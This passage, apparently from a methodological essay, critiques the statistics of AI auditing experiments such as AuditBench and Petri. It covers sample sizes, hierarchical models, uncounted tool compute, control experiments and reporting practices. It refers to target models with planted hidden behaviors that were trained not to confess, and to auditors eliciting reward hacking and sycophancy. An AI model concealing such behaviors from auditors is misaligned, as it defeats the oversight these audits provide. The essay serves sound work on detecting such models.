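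Miller also gives a formula for the number of behaviors such an experiment needs. To detect a gap of *δ* in 80% of experiments, the number must be at least 2.80² times the variance between behaviors (including chance), divided by *δ*². With 64 runs per behavior, detecting a gap of 10 points requires about 17 behaviors, and detecting Petri's gap of 4.6 points requires about 80. Both figures are minimums because they use the smallest variance compatible with the published counts.

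New behaviors take more work than new runs, since researchers have to write training data for each one and check that the training worked. But AuditBench already has 56 target models. With the same number of models and runs, its developers could have planted 56 different behaviors once each and rotated the training methods. The error would be a little above the 2.7 points in the table, because each behavior's result would depend on a single training method. This design would also make it harder to compare training methods, which turned out to matter a great deal. It may also be hard to think of 56 distinct behaviors, since two of the existing 14, constant flattery and agreeing with mistaken users, are already similar.

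### Hierarchical models

Clustered errors show how uncertain an average is, but an auditor may also want to know how much a tool helps with each kind of behavior. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend hierarchical models for such data. For AuditBench, one could write

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*(tool) + *c*(behavior) + *d*(tool, behavior),

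where *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds. The term *b* is the tool's average effect, *c* describes how easy the behavior is to find, and *d* is the tool's extra effect on that behavior. The model assumes that the values of *d* come from a common bell curve and estimates its width from the data. A full model would have similar terms for training methods.

Partial pooling moves each behavior's estimate toward the average, and moves it further when the data on that behavior are noisy. With Petri's reports, the agent did 37.5 points better on the model that defers to users. This figure has a standard error of about 8.2 points from chance, and the real differences between behaviors have a standard deviation of roughly 12. The estimate therefore keeps 12²/(12² + 8.2²), or 68%, of its distance from the average of −4.6 points, which makes the estimated gain about 24 points. This is a better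 prediction for a new set of runs than the original 37.5, because an extreme result is usually partly luck.

Luettgau and colleagues say that the method is stable with fewer than 20 results per group and needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the effects together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the method to check whether ending evaluations early changes their results. It pairs each question's scores from the full and shortened evaluations, then pools the differences from all its experiments in a hierarchical model.

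Pooling replaces a correction only if the model estimates the width of the bell curve correctly. Fourteen behaviors are enough to estimate it roughly. With two training methods for planting a behavior, the estimate depends mainly on the prior, the analyst's assumption before seeing the data. A hierarchical model makes that assumption explicit, but it doesn't make up for having only two methods.

### Work outside the token limit

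Better statistics can show that a tool's lead is real but not what caused it. The tool may have led because it did more work, for example. AuditBench limits its agent to writing 25,000 tokens per run but doesn't count the output of the agent's tools toward that limit.

| Configuration | Work that doesn't count toward the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Chat alone | the target model's answers |
| Scaffolded tools | 20 or 100 prompts per call, written by a second model, with up to 128 tokens of output from the target for each |
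| Petri's reports | about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target model, each scored by a judge |
| Activation oracles | five queries for every token position in 50 prompts |

One large call to a scaffolded tool can return 12,800 tokens of text from the target model, and two such calls can return more than the agent is allowed to write in the whole run. Petri uses each of 106 starting instructions three times, which produces 318 conversations, and the agent sees the 50 that a judge rated most concerning or bizarre. Spread over 16 runs, the 318 conversations amount to about 20 extra conversations per run.

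Petri's reports didn't help the agent on average despite this extra work, so equal budgets would only make them look worse. For the scaffolded tools, the extra work may explain much of the lead. On average, text completion, user sampling and prefilling helped only in their scaffolded versions. Scaffolding added 17 to 23 points to each of these quite different ways of prompting, and in all the scaffolded versions a second model writes many varied prompts at once. AuditBench has no scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so we can't tell how much of the gain scaffolded chat would have achieved.

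A limit on how much the agent itself writes can be reasonable. It shows how much a tool helps an agent with limited attention, which may be nearly all that a company with plenty of computing power cares about. But a reader who sees the same limit for every configuration could easily assume that they all use the same amount of computing power.

### Control experiments

The most direct remedy is to give every configuration the same total budget, counting the tokens of every model involved, including the target model and the judge that scores Petri's conversations. Tokens from a large model are more expensive than tokens from a small one, so it makes sense to measure the budget in money or processor time. The chat-only configuration could use its surplus for a longer run or for several parallel runs whose findings another agent combines. Combining runs this way more than tripled the success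 rate of Anthropic's 2025 investigator, so it would be a much stronger baseline than a single run. Reporting success at several budgets would also show whether the ranking of the tools changes with the budget, as the ranking of fuzzers sometimes changes during a long trial.

A second control would replace the tool with the same volume of unguided prompting. On each call, another model would write 100 ordinary questions, without hints from the agent, and return the target's answers. If this control reached 50%, the agent would mostly need more text from the target, and the special prompting formats would add little. If it stayed near 35%, the gain would be due to the formats. The random version of DARWIN served the same purpose for a fuzzer.

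A third control would keep the tool but make its output uninformative. While the agent audits a model with a planted concern for animal welfare, the experimenter could give it Petri's reports on the original Llama, which has nothing planted in it. If the agent still did worse than with chat alone, having reports to read would itself be the distraction. If it did no worse, something in the reports on the planted model must mislead it.

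*Audit tools of the trade* shows how much such a control can change a conclusion. In its experiments, Petri's auditor received records of how the target model had behaved on a related benchmark, which were meant to help it learn what brings out bad behavior. For reward hacking, the judges' scores rose with all four combinations of auditor and target model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. But the auditor had also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and in a follow-up the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The records seem to have added little, but without this control the whole increase would have been attributed to them. With another research group's starting instructions for reward hacking, the records had no visible effect on the same judges' scores.

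Finally, an experimenter can compare a configuration with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For AuditBench, an experimenter would randomly split the chat-only runs in half and analyze the halves as if they came from different tools. If the analysis often finds a significant difference, its standard errors are too small. This test detects mistakes in handling random variation between runs, but not a failure to treat behaviors as a sample, because both halves are tested on the same behaviors.

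### Development models and the choice of agent

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 target models. These 12 models cover six behaviors, each planted in both ways, and all had supervised training against confessing. The researchers used them, for example, to choose how strongly to steer a model and how much of the sparse autoencoder's output to discard.

The 12 development models also count in the main results. Deferring to users and animal welfare are both among the six development behaviors, and the 64 published runs on each must come from all four of its target models. Another 12 models share a behavior with a development model. The remaining 32 models have eight behaviors that were not used in development.

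Tuning is unlikely to have created the main pattern. The developers chose the settings using quick tests of each tool's output, not by maximizing the agent's success, and the tools known to have been tuned this way did not perform best. If the developers also refined the scaffolded tools' prompts on these models, part of those tools' lead may not carry over to new models. Reporting the results for the 32 remaining models separately would settle whether it does, without any new runs.

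The results also depend on Claude Haiku 4.5, which served as the agent, wrote the prompts for the scaffolded tools, and conducted Petri's conversations. Replacing it everywhere would therefore change some of the tools as well as the agent.

*Audit tools of the trade* used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and found that results depended on which one ran the audit. Giving Grok a real codebase as inspiration reduced the reward hacking it elicited, from 4.8 to 1.3 with one target model and from 3.9 to 1.8 with the other. GPT-5.6 elicited hardly any reward hacking even without the codebase, so the codebase could not reduce it much. For sycophancy, the codebase had opposite effects on GPT-5.6's audits of two target models. The paper recommends trying several auditor models in a pilot. Two auditors are enough to show that the choice matters, but far too few to estimate how a tool would perform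 with auditors in general.

### What auditing papers report

The two experiments differ considerably in what they report.

| | AuditBench | *Audit tools of the trade* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviors | 14 | 3 |
| Target models | 56, from one base model | 2 |
| Auditor models | 1 | 2 |
| Runs | 16 per tool and target model | 20 per resource and auditor-target pair |
| Uncertainty | none given for the gap between Petri's reports and chat | 95% intervals and significance tests |
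| Many comparisons | no correction stated for that gap | Holm's method |
| Baseline | chat alone | auditor without extra resources, plus the abstract-only control for reward hacking |

Holm's method is a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. With twelve tests, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

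*Audit tools of the trade* also accounts for missing runs, which can bias a comparison. When GPT-5.6 audited for harmful compliance, safety filters blocked the runs where it had no extra resource and those where it had the benchmark records, but not those where it had the codebase. Comparing the remaining runs would have been misleading, so the paper excludes GPT-5.6 from its analysis of harmful compliance.

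Its statistics are more careful than AuditBench's, but it covers only three behaviors, far fewer than AuditBench. It analyzes each one separately and doesn't estimate results for behaviors in general. Its main experiment also uses a single codebase, so the 20 runs per combination can't show whether other codebases have the same effect. With 20 runs, the experiment can reliably detect only a large difference for any one pair, so its failure to find consistent effects on harmful compliance (*p* = 0.055) and sycophancy (*p* = 0.095) is weak evidence that there are none.

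Two papers can't show what is typical of auditing research, as a random sample of 150 papers could for fuzzing. But earlier auditing experiments also had the problem of few targets. Anthropic's 2025 investigator, for example, was tested on only one.

Luettgau and colleagues write that most AI evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the status quo as either reporting no uncertainty or applying statistics directly to a judge model's raw scores. The second practice treats the judge's mistakes as data, so even a correctly calculated interval can be centered on the wrong value.

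### Does a pilot study need this much rigor?

One could object that these standards are too high for a young field. AuditBench is an early attempt to compare auditing tools on many models, and its main use is to show which tools deserve more work. A false lead wastes some development time, and a later experiment will expose it. Demanding 80 behaviors and a full set of controls could mean that nobody runs the first experiment. The largest effects, such as the advantage of scaffolded text completion, are visible without either.

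The objection holds for significance thresholds, since a researcher choosing which tool to improve next doesn't need *p* < 0.05. It is a weaker reason to leave out the error calculation, because clustered errors need no new runs and the whole calculation for Petri's reports takes a few minutes. Publishing the success rates for each target model as numbers would let others run the same calculation for the other tools.

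Tools selected for their pilot results also tend to look better than they are. Suppose twelve tools were all exactly as good as chat alone, and each measured gap had an independent error of 3.9 points. On average, the top-scoring tool would appear to be 6 points better than chat alone. Someone who then developed that tool further and compared it only with its own pilot result would see a decline that the changes didn't cause.

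The rigor an evaluation needs depends on how people will use the result. If a company decides to release a model partly because an auditing agent found nothing wrong with it, the agent's success rate on new behaviors matters, and an interval for that rate that is much too narrow could lead to a bad decision. A pilot can help prepare for that use by providing the two quantities that Miller's formula requires, the variation between behaviors and the variation between runs. Researchers can then calculate, before training any models for the next experiment, how many behaviors it needs.
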